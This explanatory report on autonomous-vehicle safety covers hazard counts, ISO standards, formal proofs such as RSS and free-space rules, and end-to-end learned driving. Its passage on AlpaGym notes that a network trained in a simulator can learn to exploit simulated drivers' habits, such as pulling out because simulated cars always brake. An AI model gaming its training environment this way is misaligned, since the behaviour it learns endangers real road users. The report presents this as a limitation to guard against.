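Sifakis and Harel suggest "relative verification", in which engineers prove that the conventional parts are correct, assuming that the learned parts are. They concede that somebody must first define "correct" for a learned part, presumably in terms of probabilities. For the braking car, engineers might prove that it always brakes when perception reports a pedestrian, and never otherwise. This would be useful because it would rule out the planning software as the cause of a braking error, but it wouldn't show how often perception reports pedestrians who aren't there.

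### Are 176 hazards too many?

Engineers traditionally build mechanisms to detect, contain, and recover from each hazard they identify. Sifakis and Harel argue that the number of cases makes this impractical for autonomous systems, except for easily identified risks such as electromechanical failures. They cite an analysis that found nine categories of risk and 176 types of hazard.

The figures come from Continental, and Lammering and Abdulkhaleq (2016), in *A systematic approach based on STPA for developing a dependable architecture*, give the breakdown:

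| Category | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Control, such as loss of steering or braking | 47 |
| Model of the surroundings | 34 |
| Decision-making | 30 |
| Object detection | 23 |
| Security | 15 |
| Data communication | 10 |
| Localisation and mapping | 8 |
| Defects in individual control units | 5 |
| Road-surface detection | 4 |

A total of 176 isn't alarming, given that NHTSA wrote 202 requirements for accelerator control alone, but the breakdown is more worrying. Only 5 are defects in a single electronic control unit, the kind of fault engineers have the best tools for. Another 87 concern detecting objects, modelling the surroundings or deciding what to do.

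The Continental team found them with STPA (systems-theoretic process analysis), which treats an accident as a failure of control. Analysts diagram which part commands which and what feedback it gets, then ask when giving or withholding a command would be dangerous. One danger the team identified was a planner that sends no path while the car is approaching something too fast. STPA can find hazards in which no part has failed, which makes it an advance on methods that start from a broken component.

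ISO 26262 requires engineers to rate each hazard in each relevant situation, so the number of cases multiplies. Sifakis and Harel mention a US government list of 37 situations that lead to crashes. Pairing those with 176 hazards gives 6,512 cases, and counting each pair separately for day and night and for wet and dry conditions gives 26,048. Many of the pairs would make no sense, and engineers could treat others together. A large company could probably rate the rest.

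Showing that the list was complete would be much harder. Lammering and Abdulkhaleq call this an unsolved problem in their own analysis. Their counts also depend on how the analysts work. For 176 hazards, the 2016 slides report 229 hazardous scenarios, while the 2017 paper by Abdulkhaleq and colleagues reports 129 for the same number of hazards. One requirement in the slides is "The AD vehicle should react in all situations correct", which is indisputable but impossible to test. Sifakis and Harel say engineers now tend to handle hard-to-predict hazards with checks while the car is running, rather than with mechanisms designed in advance for each hazard.

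### What undecidability rules out

Sifakis and Harel base their case against formal verification on undecidability, which becomes a problem when the number of components isn't fixed. If a system has a fixed number of components, each with a limited number of states, a computer can in principle check everything that could happen. For example, three traffic-light controllers with four states each have only 64 combinations. But the number of cars in traffic isn't fixed, so verifying a set of traffic rules requires showing that they work for any number of cars.

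Sometimes a single argument can verify a system for every possible number of components, but no general procedure can do this for all systems. A row of identical components can carry out a simple computer's program by passing messages along the row, with each component storing one square of the computer's memory. A row of n components can carry out any run that needs no more than n squares. Asking whether a row of some length ever reaches the state "finished" is therefore the same as asking whether the program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can answer that for all programs.

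This result rules out a universal tool for checking traffic rules, but it does not rule out proofs about particular sets of rules. The 2015 book that Sifakis and Harel cite for the result also surveys the cases that computers can decide. Sifakis and Harel's first example of an architecture with a variable number of parts is the token ring, in which components take turns by passing a token round a circle. For some token rings, computer scientists have shown that if a property holds in a few small rings, it holds in all larger ones.

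The argument is even weaker for a single car. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the ego vehicle always keeps enough distance to stop behind the car in front. The proof involves only those two cars, so it holds however many others are on the road, as long as the car in front never brakes harder than the engineer assumed. Sifakis and Harel accept that engineers can prove a collision-avoidance system correct under stated conditions.

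The number of road users within range of the car's sensors is also limited. Twenty road users with ten possible states each have 10²⁰ combinations, and a computer checking a billion per second would take about 3,000 years to check them all. The problem is decidable because it is finite, but solving it is infeasible without some way of simplifying it. In practice, the number of cases and the lack of a definition of "pedestrian" are much bigger obstacles than undecidability.

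### What the newer standards add

Safety engineers knew that ISO 26262 didn't cover the phantom pedestrian. ISO published a first document on the problem in 2019 and a full standard, ISO 21448, in 2022. The newer standard deals with the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which covers harm from a system that works as designed but whose specification or performance isn't good enough, or from foreseeable misuse. Sifakis and Harel cite ISO 26262 but not ISO 21448, which weakens their account of what traditional engineers can offer.

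Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, explain how ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas. For unintended braking, the areas might contain cases like these:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car stops for a person on a crossing in daylight | Low sun beneath a bridge casts shadows that perception takes for a pedestrian |
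| Unknown | The car correctly ignores an odd reflection that nobody had thought of | A pattern on a lorry that nobody had thought of makes the car brake hard |

Engineers have to reduce the risk from both kinds of hazardous scenario. Once they know about the bridge, they can improve the camera, make the car check its radar before braking hard, or remove that road from the operational design domain (ODD). They can find unknown scenarios like the lorry only by searching for them in simulation and on the road. They can then work on each one they find.

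This is a sensible answer to the complaint that nobody can list every requirement in advance, because ISO 21448 assumes the list is incomplete. The company still has to decide when to stop looking for missing requirements, so it sets an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum number of needless hard stops per thousand hours, and produces evidence that the car meets it. ISO 21448 doesn't supply the number, and the experts at the 2024 seminar complained that it gives no guidance on "how safe is safe enough". They also called the standard "notoriously ambiguous" when applied to machine learning.

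Patel and colleagues reviewed 51 papers on SOTIF from 2018 to 2023 and found many limitations that the researchers had acknowledged. One proposed system for detecting when a car was outside its ODD had never run in real traffic. A study of how weather affects object detection covered only fog. Some of the accident analysis used a database of crashes in Germany, which may not represent other countries. This evidence suggests that research on how to apply the standard was at an early stage in 2023. Companies may be further ahead than their publications suggest, but they keep much of this work private. According to the seminar, they treat their training data as a competitive advantage, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge the networks trained on it.

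ISO published a document specifically about AI, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which requires less agreement than a full international standard. It extends both earlier standards to learned components. Companies have to derive the component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, specify what the training and test data must contain, and analyse the component's errors. They also have to monitor the component after launch and set out an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Kuwajima and colleagues' idea that data should have its own requirements is now part of official guidance.

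ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, and it leaves the company to decide how good a component must be. The company also has to work out what an error rate in the laboratory means on the road. Troubitsyna and colleagues regard this as one of the most pressing problems in the field, because safety is a property of the whole car and there is no agreed way to calculate it from a network's test scores. If a new version of the network recognises 99.5 per cent of pedestrians instead of 99 per cent, it misses half as many in the test images. How many fewer the car would hit depends on which ones the network still misses, for how long, and how fast the car is travelling.

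## Can safe driving be written as mathematics and proved?

Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels, but once perception has produced a list of positions and speeds, much of the remaining problem concerns distances, which engineers can calculate. A group from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, has used such calculations to prove that cars which follow certain rules don't collide. So have Sifakis and his Verimag colleague Marius Bozga, which is surprising because Sifakis and Harel had called it infeasible to verify the global properties of autonomous systems.

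### How much distance is enough?

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) present the Mobileye model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They concede that no car can be sure of avoiding every crash, because a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if the car beside it swerves into it. They aim instead to prove that a car never causes a crash. They base their idea of cause on the legal duty of care, which requires people to act with reasonable care when they could hurt others, and turn this duty into five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, be careful where you can't see, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

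The first rule leads to a formula. Suppose a follower is travelling at speed v_r behind a leader at speed v_f, and the leader suddenly brakes at b_max, the hardest braking anyone could reasonably expect. The follower takes ρ seconds to respond and, in the worst case, accelerates at rate a during that time. It then brakes at b_min or harder.

While responding, the follower travels v_r ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ. A car that brakes at b from speed v needs v²/2b to stop, so the follower needs another (v_r + aρ)²/2b_min. The leader travels v_f²/2b_max before it stops. The initial gap has to make up the difference:

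d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

If this is negative, the minimum gap is zero. Comparing stopping points is enough because RSS assumes that the follower brakes less hard than the leader. If the two speeds are ever equal, the leader is the slower car from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour), and the follower accelerates at 3 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds. It then brakes at no less than 4 m/s², while the leader may brake at up to 8 m/s². The follower travels 15.4 metres while responding and up to another 124 while braking, and the leader may stop in 56.3, so the follower needs a gap of about 83 metres. If the follower is sure to brake at 6 m/s² or more, its longest braking distance falls to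 82.7 metres and the gap to about 42. The proof is equally valid in both cases, but changing one assumption about brakes, tyres and road surface halves the required gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, with different ones for wet or icy roads.

A gap that is safe now may not be safe in a second, so RSS also defines a proper response. When the gap falls below the minimum, the follower has ρ seconds in which it may do anything except accelerate harder than a. It must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof is by induction, starting with the cars at a safe distance. At the moment the gap becomes unsafe, it has only just fallen to the minimum, which is enough for the proper response to work. The follower gets back to a safe gap or stops without touching the leader, and the same argument then applies again.

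*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) rebuilt this part of RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for software that controls moving machines, and proved that the model avoids collisions along the lane. The proof also applies to code generated from the model, which removes one possible source of error. A company can use the same formula as an onboard check on a learned driver.

### Cars alongside, junctions and pedestrians

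Two cars can collide only if they are too close both along the road and across it. RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance, and under its rules a situation is dangerous only when both distances are unsafe. The distance that became unsafe last determines what each car must do. If a car in the next lane drifts towards the ego vehicle until the sideways distance also becomes unsafe, that car must stop drifting and the ego vehicle must not move towards it. If the other car keeps coming, the ego vehicle must brake or move away if it can do so without endangering anyone else.

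A driver whose route has priority at a junction may assume that drivers on other routes will wait. But if a car is already stuck in the junction and she has room to stop, she has to stop for it, even on a green light.

RSS treats pedestrians the same way, with smaller numbers. Someone standing in a residential street who takes half a second to respond, and who speeds up and slows down at 2 m/s², could move half a metre before stopping again. The car must therefore be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around her. But if she is waiting at a crossing with a red light, the car may assume that she will stay there. If she steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS, even though she is just as badly hurt. RSS therefore limits the crashes that are the car's fault, and a separate argument is needed to establish how many people its cars would injure.

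Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that if every road user follows the rules, there are no collisions. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) considers this a sensible way to define safety, but claims only that it guarantees a car won't cause a collision within the next one or two seconds.

### Giving each car its own stretch of road

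Bozga and Sifakis rely on a principle they call rights-based responsibility, for which they cite RSS. Traffic rules give each vehicle a stretch of road ahead, called its free space, and the vehicle is responsible only for driving safely within it. If no two free spaces overlap and every vehicle stays inside its own, no vehicles collide.

*Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2022) describes an earlier version in which a central computer hands out the free spaces. It uses assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each part of a system guarantees something on condition that the other parts meet their guarantees. Each car guarantees that it will stay in its free space, assuming that it can do so to begin with. The computer guarantees that the next set of free spaces won't overlap, assuming that the current ones don't and that every car has stayed in its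 own. Each guarantee supplies what the other assumes, so together they keep the cars apart in every cycle.

Real roads have no such computer. Bozga and Sifakis (2024), in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, have each car work out its free space from what it can see. They argue that a car only ever faces three types of configuration:

- In a road configuration, there is no junction in view, and the car only has to deal with what is ahead in its lane.
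- In a merging configuration, its route joins a road or lane where other vehicles have priority. Overtaking is two merges, one out and one back.
- In a crossing configuration, its route crosses other traffic at a yield sign, stop sign or traffic light.

Two functions describe what the car can physically do. The braking function B(v) is the distance the car needs to stop from speed v. The speed control function C takes the current speed and a list of the speed limits ahead, and gives the largest speed change the car can make in the next cycle and still meet every limit. An obstacle counts as a speed limit of zero. In Bozga and Sifakis's example, the limit is 100 kilometres per hour for 40 metres, then 50 for another 100 metres, and then the car must stop. A car that can brake at 3.4 m/s² can meet these limits if it starts at 60 kilometres per hour, as long as it doesn't accelerate fully. If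 it starts at 90, it can't slow to 50 in time. C has no value in that case, so the method has to make sure the car never gets into that situation.

Merges and crossings have two phases. In the cautious phase, the car approaches as though it will have to stop at the sign. It enters the progress phase only when a clearance condition holds, and then it goes as quickly as it safely can, staying able to stop behind the vehicle ahead. At a yield sign on a crossing, the condition is

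V_a × t + B(V_a) ≤ d_a

where t is the time that the ego vehicle needs to clear the junction, d_a is the distance of the approaching car from the crossing point, and V_a is the speed limit on that car's road.

In the left-turn example, the oncoming car was 100 metres away, the speed limit might have been 50 km/h, and the turn took five seconds. At a yield sign with the same numbers, an approaching car driving at the limit would travel 69 metres during the crossing and need another 24 to stop at 4 m/s². The total is about 94 metres, less than the 100 available, so the ego vehicle goes. But the condition uses the speed limit, not the car's actual speed. If the approaching car is travelling at 70 km/h, it is less than three metres from the crossing point when the ego vehicle gets clear.

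### Why the proof works

The main theorem is that if every vehicle starts in a safe configuration and follows these policies, the vehicles never collide or break the traffic rules the policies cover. The proof goes one cycle at a time.

A configuration is safe if every car can stop within its free space and every car in the progress phase meets its clearance condition. Free spaces therefore don't overlap. In a lane, a car's free space ends at or before the vehicle in front. At a crossing, two free spaces could overlap only if both extended over the crossing point, but the clearance condition leaves the approaching car room to brake before that point, and its free space is never longer than the distance it needs to brake from the speed limit. During each cycle, every car moves only within its own free space, so no cars touch. Anything already ahead of a car moves forward, and anything new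 that appears there is far enough away for the car to stop. The configuration is therefore still safe when the next cycle begins.

The argument does not depend on the number of cars, so the theorem holds for any number. Undecidability does not rule out the proof, because the proof concerns one particular set of rules.

To extend the result from single configurations to a whole route, Bozga and Sifakis add four conditions, which they call mild:

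1. Stretches of ordinary road separate all junctions and merges, so a car never has to deal with two at once.
2. The furthest point that a car can see never moves back towards it, and a car at the entrance to a junction can see the whole junction.
3. Speed limits are well spaced and never rise on the way into a junction.
4. The control cycle is short enough. With braking at 3.4 m/s² and a lowest speed limit of 5 kilometres per hour, it can last at most 0.2 seconds.

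A cycle of a tenth of a second easily meets the fourth condition. The first condition excludes many city streets, where junctions are only a few metres apart.

The proof also leaves out the left turn that opened this report. It assumes that when two routes cross at traffic lights, at least one has a red light, but a car turning left on a plain green light crosses the path of oncoming cars that also have green. Engineers could probably treat the turn as a yield crossing, but they would have to add that case to the proof. The pedestrian near the side street is a bigger omission, because the model's only obstacles are vehicles and signals. Bozga and Sifakis say they still need to test the method in simulation and extend it to U-turns and parking. Tests derived from the same theory have since put existing autopilots into situations where safe driving is only just possible.

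### Writing down the law

Bozga and Sifakis's cars obey speed limits, signs and lights, which is a small part of any traffic code. Other researchers have tried to formalise more of it, and Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, survey their work. Much of it uses temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. A rule about red lights could become

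always (red → (not enter until green))

which means that whenever the light is red, the car stays out of the junction until the light is green. A computer can check a planned path against this before the car follows it. Signal temporal logic also measures the margin. If a rule requires a gap of 42 metres, a gap of 50 scores +8 and a gap of 40 scores −2.

Engineers can use rules of this kind directly in a design. Bozga and Sifakis (2022) write each rule as a condition followed by a limit on speed. They then calculate free spaces from the rules, so that a car that stays inside its own space also obeys the rules. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) criticises RSS for not going this far. RSS is written as equations of motion, so nobody can work out the logical consequences of its rules. The paper proposes using deontic logic instead, which distinguishes what a driver must do from what she may do.

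Some legal duties don't specify a number, such as the German requirement to keep a "sufficient" distance from the car in front. To choose one, one group in the survey worked with legal experts and drew on court decisions and a German rule of thumb, half the speedometer reading in metres. At 108 kilometres per hour, that is 54 metres, which falls between the two RSS distances of 42 and 83 metres. Another group studied hundreds of lane changes to decide how much sideways movement counts as getting in someone's way. These are reasonable ways to choose a number, but a court could still find that 54 metres wasn't sufficient in fog.

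Exceptions are even harder to formalise. "Don't cross a solid line" is a simple rule until a stalled van blocks the lane. Researchers can add an exception that lets a car cross the line to pass a stalled vehicle "with caution", but they must then define "stalled" and "with caution". A delivery van with its hazard lights on might be stalled, or it might move off in ten seconds. New exceptions often introduce new vague terms. Manas and colleagues report that most projects cover only a subset of the rules, such as those for motorways, and that encoding even one country's full traffic code remains daunting. Some researchers use a large language model to interpret the law as the car drives. The model can handle vague wording, but it can also invent a rule or misread an exception, which defeats the purpose of a formal rule.

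### What the proofs take for granted

Sifakis (2018) says in *System Design in the Era of IoT* that models used for verification should be faithful to the real system. By that standard, the weakest assumption in both proofs is that perception is correct. Bozga and Sifakis say that they leave perception to a separate module, which gives the car an annotated map of its surroundings. If that module misses a cyclist, the car will not apply any rule to her. Smaller errors matter too. If the leader in the RSS example is travelling at 25 metres per second and perception reports 30, the calculated gap is 17 metres too short.

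On perception, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that redundant sensing could make it possible to validate a rate of 10⁻⁹ fatalities per hour of driving with only about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. This relies on at least two independent subsystems that can detect any object. As with two hardware channels, the weak point is any cause that disables both at once. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logical foundations, cites later work that extends RSS to uncertain perception.

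The proofs rest on different assumptions about other road users. The basic following rule works as long as the leader doesn't brake harder than b_max or reverse. Bozga and Sifakis's theorem requires every vehicle to follow the policies, so strictly speaking it doesn't apply to a road with even one careless human driver. That makes it more useful as a standard for designing self-driving cars than as a prediction about a taxi in present-day traffic.

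If rain limits both cars to braking at 4 m/s², the RSS gap falls from 83 metres to 27, because the leader also takes longer to stop. The danger comes when only the follower has less grip than assumed. Suppose the follower keeps the 42-metre gap, which assumes it can brake at 6 m/s², but worn tyres limit it to 4 m/s². If the leader brakes at 8 m/s², the follower hits it at about 65 kilometres per hour. The free-space theorem fails in the same way if B(v) is too short for the actual road surface.

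The two methods deal differently with what a car can't see. Bozga and Sifakis assume that a vehicle is approaching at the speed limit from the edge of view on every road that meets the car's route, and that there is an obstacle at the furthest visible point ahead. This precaution is sound unless visibility drops suddenly, as it does when the car enters a fog bank. If a car travelling at 30 metres per second could see 150 metres a moment ago and can now see only 40, it can't stop within the distance it sees, and the second condition of the theorem no longer holds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the car rule out hidden dangers that they consider unreasonable, such as a child running out from behind a parked car. Human drivers often make the same assumption, although a careful driver slows down outside a school.

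### Are the rules too cautious, and can they conflict?

A car that never moves is safe, so a proof of safety must also address whether the car makes progress. Bozga and Sifakis list behaviour they consider overcautious, such as stopping at a yield sign when the main road is clear, or never overtaking a slow lorry. They separate caution from progress to avoid this, and their car goes as soon as the clearance condition holds.

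That answers the objection about hesitating at clear junctions, but not the one about following distance. Bozga and Sifakis's car must be able to stop before the point where the leader is now, as if the leader could stop dead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the same assumption as an extreme case that prevents normal traffic flow. At 30 metres per second, with cars five metres long, the two methods compare as follows:

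| Braking the car can count on | RSS gap | Cars per lane per hour | Gap to stop before the leader's current position | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 83 m | about 1,200 | 113 m | about 900 |
| 6 m/s² | 42 m | about 2,300 | 75 m | about 1,350 |

A busy motorway lane carries roughly 2,000 cars an hour, so the free-space method would cut that flow by at least a third. Human drivers would also pull into a 113-metre gap, often closer than the theorem allows. In return, Bozga and Sifakis don't have to guess how hard the car ahead can brake, and their car stops in time even if the car ahead hits a wall.

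Their method can also be too cautious at a blind junction. The yield crossing above needed 94 metres of clear road. If a building limits the view to 60 metres, the car that the method assumes is at the edge of view is always too close, and the ego vehicle waits forever. A human driver would edge forward until she could see.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made usefulness an explicit goal of RSS, alongside agreement with human judgement and ease of verification. *Vision Zero* (2019) likewise presents RSS as allowing agile driving, and adapts it to preventive braking in cars with human drivers. But RSS allows this partly by leaving some cases out of its guarantee. When one car follows another, the leader may hide a stationary car. To be able to stop in time at 30 metres per second, a follower that can brake at 10 m/s² would need 45 metres of clear road, more than many motorway drivers leave.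 RSS lets it follow more closely by assuming that the leader is keeping a safe distance too. If the leader swerves round the stationary car at the last moment, the follower may hit it, and under RSS neither of those two cars is responsible.

The rules might also conflict, for example by requiring a car to brake for the vehicle ahead and speed up for a lorry behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that they chose the rules to make this impossible. RSS never requires a car to speed up because somebody is approaching from behind. The car works out a limit on its acceleration for each other road user and obeys the strictest, which also satisfies the rest. Where roads meet at an angle, responses to two road users could require the car to move in different directions, so RSS defines every response as braking along or across the car's own route.

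This deals with conflicts within RSS but not between RSS and the law, as when a car can avoid a collision only by crossing a solid line. Manas and colleagues describe "rulebooks", which rank rules so that the car follows the more important one when two conflict. Protecting pedestrians ranks above traffic law, and traffic law ranks above customs such as taking turns at a merge. The four-way stop also needs a ranking, for when two cars stop at exactly the same moment. Bozga and Sifakis's proof assumes this never happens, but they suggest a fixed order of priority between the entrances in case it does.

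## How do end-to-end driving systems work, and why do companies build them?

Traffic rules are hard to formalize when they include exceptions, such as passing a stalled van "with caution". Most drivers manage this easily, though few could explain how they decide when it is safe to go. The builders of an end-to-end system don't need that explanation, because they record camera images while people drive and train a neural network to produce similar driving from those images.

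End-to-end driving dates back to the late 1980s, when Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a small neural network that turned a coarse camera image into a steering direction. In 2016 a team at the chipmaker NVIDIA trained a much larger network to steer, using about 72 hours of recorded driving. Current systems output a path for the next several seconds, so they also decide when to turn at a junction and whom to give way to, which neither earlier network did.

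### Learning from recordings

Each training example pairs what the sensors recorded with what the driver did next. For the left turn, the recording might hold the last few images from each camera, the car's recent motion and the instruction to turn left, paired with the driver's path over the next six seconds as she waits for the oncoming car and then turns. At first the network outputs a useless path. The training software measures how far that path is from the driver's, works out how each weight contributed to the difference, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. After many millions of such adjustments, the network's paths resemble the drivers'. This is called imitation learning, and its simplest form, which only copies recordings, is called behaviour cloning.

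NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) describes a model trained on roughly 115,000 hours of driving video, about 13 years' worth. It outputs 64 points, which give the car's position every tenth of a second for the next 6.4 seconds. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, the model works internally with acceleration and curvature, so a car could physically follow its paths.

Copying the average driver can be dangerous. If half the recorded drivers went left at a fork and half went right, the path with the smallest average error runs between the two roads. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), from the research lab KE:SAI, describes how the lab trained a small driving network that uses a diffusion planner to avoid this problem. The planner starts from random numbers and refines them into a path over several steps. It can learn that left and right are both good answers and produce a path that follows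 one of them.

A network can also imitate drivers well by relying on the wrong inputs. In most recorded driving, a car's speed changes little within a second. A network that receives the current speed can therefore score well by repeating it and making little use of the camera images, but it will then brake too late when the car ahead slows down. Researchers call this the copycat problem. Navigation data causes a similar problem. KE:SAI's network can receive target points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead on its route, and networks trained with such points tend to steer towards a point even when it lies off the road.

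KE:SAI's remedy is to withhold the target points until the last stage of training. The network first learns to identify roads and vehicles in the images, then learns to plan a path using the current speed but no target points. In the last stage, the software removes each of the three points 91 per cent of the time, so about three-quarters of the examples still have none (0.91³ ≈ 0.75). Designing these stages takes a good deal of human judgement about what the network should learn, even though none of them is a driving rule.

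### Why small mistakes grow

Careful drivers stay near the middle of their lane, so the recordings contain few examples of a car that has strayed half a metre to one side. When the network makes a small steering error, it receives an image unlike most of its training data, so its next path is likely to be worse, and the car strays further. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, call this a compounding of errors.

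Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step when the situation resembles the recordings, and let T be the number of steps. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the expected number of mistakes would be εT. At ten steps a second, 100 seconds of driving takes 1,000 steps, so with ε = 10⁻⁴ the expected number would be 0.1.

In the worst case, the first mistake takes the car into a situation that the recordings don't cover, and every later step is wrong as well. A first mistake at step 1 spoils all 1,000 steps, while one at step 1,000 spoils only the last. Adding up the possibilities gives

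ε × (1 + 2 + … + T) = εT(T + 1)/2

or about 50 wrong steps, some 500 times as many as before. (The exact figure is 48, because the sum ignores the small chance that an earlier mistake has already happened.) Theorists usually quote the simpler upper limit εT², which is 100 here. Either way, the number grows with the square of the length of the drive, so a drive twice as long has about four times as many wrong steps.

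The results would be uneven, which the average doesn't show. About 90 per cent of these drives would contain no mistakes. In the other 10 per cent, the car would make a mistake about halfway through, on average, and never recover. A developer who watched five drives would probably see no mistakes.

Real cars usually do better than the worst case, because a car that strays by ten centimetres can often get back. If it always recovers within ten steps, the expected number of wrong steps is at most 10εT, or one in this example. Recovery therefore matters more than a modest improvement in ε, since halving ε would still leave about 25 wrong steps in the worst case.

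The builders of ALVINN and of NVIDIA's 2016 network taught recovery by altering the images. They made the car appear to have drifted, and paired each altered image with the steering that would bring it back. Ross and colleagues proposed a more general method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train the network on recordings of an expert.
2. Let the network drive, and record the situations it gets into.
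3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of them.
4. Add these answers to the training data, retrain the network and repeat.

The network's error rate now covers the situations that its own driving produces. If the expert could recover from any single mistake within k steps, the total grows in proportion to kεT rather than the square of T. DAgger requires repeated training, and Ross and colleagues say that the number of rounds grows almost in proportion to the length of the task. DAgger also can't help when even an expert couldn't recover, such as after the car has pulled out in front of a lorry that is too close to stop.

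Error that grows with the square of the number of steps is a worst case, and theorists still disagree about how well it describes practice. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) re-examines how the number of steps affects imitation learning, and derives guarantees for a version of DAgger that uses a different measure of training error.

On public roads, step 2 would mean putting a system that drives poorly in traffic. A company can instead use a safety driver or a simulator, or learn from cars that already drive well. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a way to learn from such cars. Software called the Critic finds poor driving in recordings from Waymo's driverless cars, and Waymo generates better alternatives to use as training data. Waymo once relied mainly on recordings of human drivers but now has far more from its own cars.

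### Practising in a simulator

A recording shows what the driver did, but not what would have happened if she had acted differently. If the ego vehicle changes lanes in a replay, the car alongside still follows its recorded path, even if that path now goes straight through the ego vehicle. Engineers call a test against a fixed recording open-loop. In a closed-loop test, the simulator carries out each of the network's actions and produces new camera images to match, and the simulated road users may react.

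Such a simulator needs realistic images of events that never took place. Waymo (2026) introduced one called the Waymo World Model, which generates camera images and data from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. In Waymo's demonstration, the simulation begins with a real encounter with a vehicle going the wrong way and continues with generated images as the self-driving car evades it.

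Closed-loop simulation makes reinforcement learning possible. The network tries things out, software scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. NVIDIA's training system, AlpaGym, uses a method in which the network makes several attempts from the same starting point and the software compares each score with the group's average. Suppose it attempts the left turn four times:

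| Attempt | Score |
|---|---|
| Waits for the oncoming car, then turns | 8 |
| Turns at once and just gets clear | 5 |
| Never turns | 3 |
| Turns at once and collides | −20 |

The average score is −1, so training makes the collision much less likely and the other three outcomes more likely, including never turning. In later rounds without collisions, the remaining scores average about 5.3, and only waiting and then turning scores higher. The network can therefore learn a good turn without a human example.

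These scores are made up for illustration, but developers also have to choose the scores for a real system. If a developer values short trips and gives the narrow turn 9 instead of 5, training will favour squeezing through the gap. Reinforcement learning therefore brings back some of the work that companies hoped to avoid by giving up hand-written rules. They no longer specify every action, but they still have to assign numbers to delay, discomfort and danger. Waymo gets part of its scoring from the Critic. NVIDIA's AlpaJudge, a model calibrated against human judgements, scores the quality of a driving model's written reasoning.

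NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports that closed-loop reinforcement learning improved a small model's simulated driving by 48.9 per cent over the best version without it. But AlpaGym is built on AlpaSim, the simulator that NVIDIA also uses for testing, and a network can learn to rely on habits of simulated drivers that real drivers don't share. If every simulated car brakes when the ego vehicle pulls out, the network will learn to pull out even when a real driver might not brake.

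### Fitting the network into a car

The largest networks use too much memory and are too slow to run in a car. Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters, which are adjustable numbers such as its weights. NVIDIA measured its peak memory use at about 76 gigabytes on a data-centre processor, but the company's in-car computer, DRIVE AGX Thor, has 64 gigabytes.

Companies deal with this by distillation, in which a large "teacher" network trains a small "student". The teacher processes many scenes in a data centre, and the student learns to reproduce its paths or its internal numbers. The student can therefore learn from scenes that no person has labelled. Waymo says distillation produces better small networks. Developers can also save memory by storing each parameter less precisely. At 16 bits each, 34 billion parameters take up 68 gigabytes, compared with 17 gigabytes at 4 bits.

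NVIDIA offers Alpamayo 2 Super as a teacher and does not intend it to drive a car directly. Its in-car model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, has a backbone of 2 billion parameters and a separate part that produces the path. The 34-billion-parameter Super also has a path-producing part, of 2.3 billion parameters, which is not the same as Edge. To save time, Edge writes out its reasoning only when it needs to. An AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's page gives the time from camera image to path as 160 to 190 milliseconds. If that is correct, a car on a motorway would travel about five metres before the path was ready, and the delay is longer than the tenth of a second that Sifakis and Harel allow for the whole cycle. As of August 2026, NVIDIA expected the first production cars with distilled Alpamayo models around the end of the year or early in 2027.

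A compressed student network can fail in situations that its teacher network handles, so a company has to test the student network that will run in the car. NVIDIA advises developers to follow the V-model and test both the parts and the whole. This is sensible advice, but a distilled network lacks the readable design that the V-model requires.

### Three designs called "end-to-end"

"End-to-end" can describe how engineers train a system or what the finished system looks like inside, and much confusion comes from mixing up the two. Companies now build at least three kinds of system that somebody calls end-to-end:

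| Design | What an engineer can read besides the sensor data and the path | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | Little or nothing, unless the developer adds further outputs | Wayve, Tesla |
| Jointly trained parts | Objects, road layout and predicted movements | Waymo |
| Vision-language-action model | Written reasons and named manoeuvres | NVIDIA |

These placements are rough because companies publish much less about the software in their cars than about their research. A company can also combine the designs, for example by adding written reasons to a system that already lists objects.

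Wayve, a British company, has the clearest example of a single-network driving system. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Wayve trained one large model to handle the entire driving task. Tesla has also replaced its older modular code with an end-to-end design.

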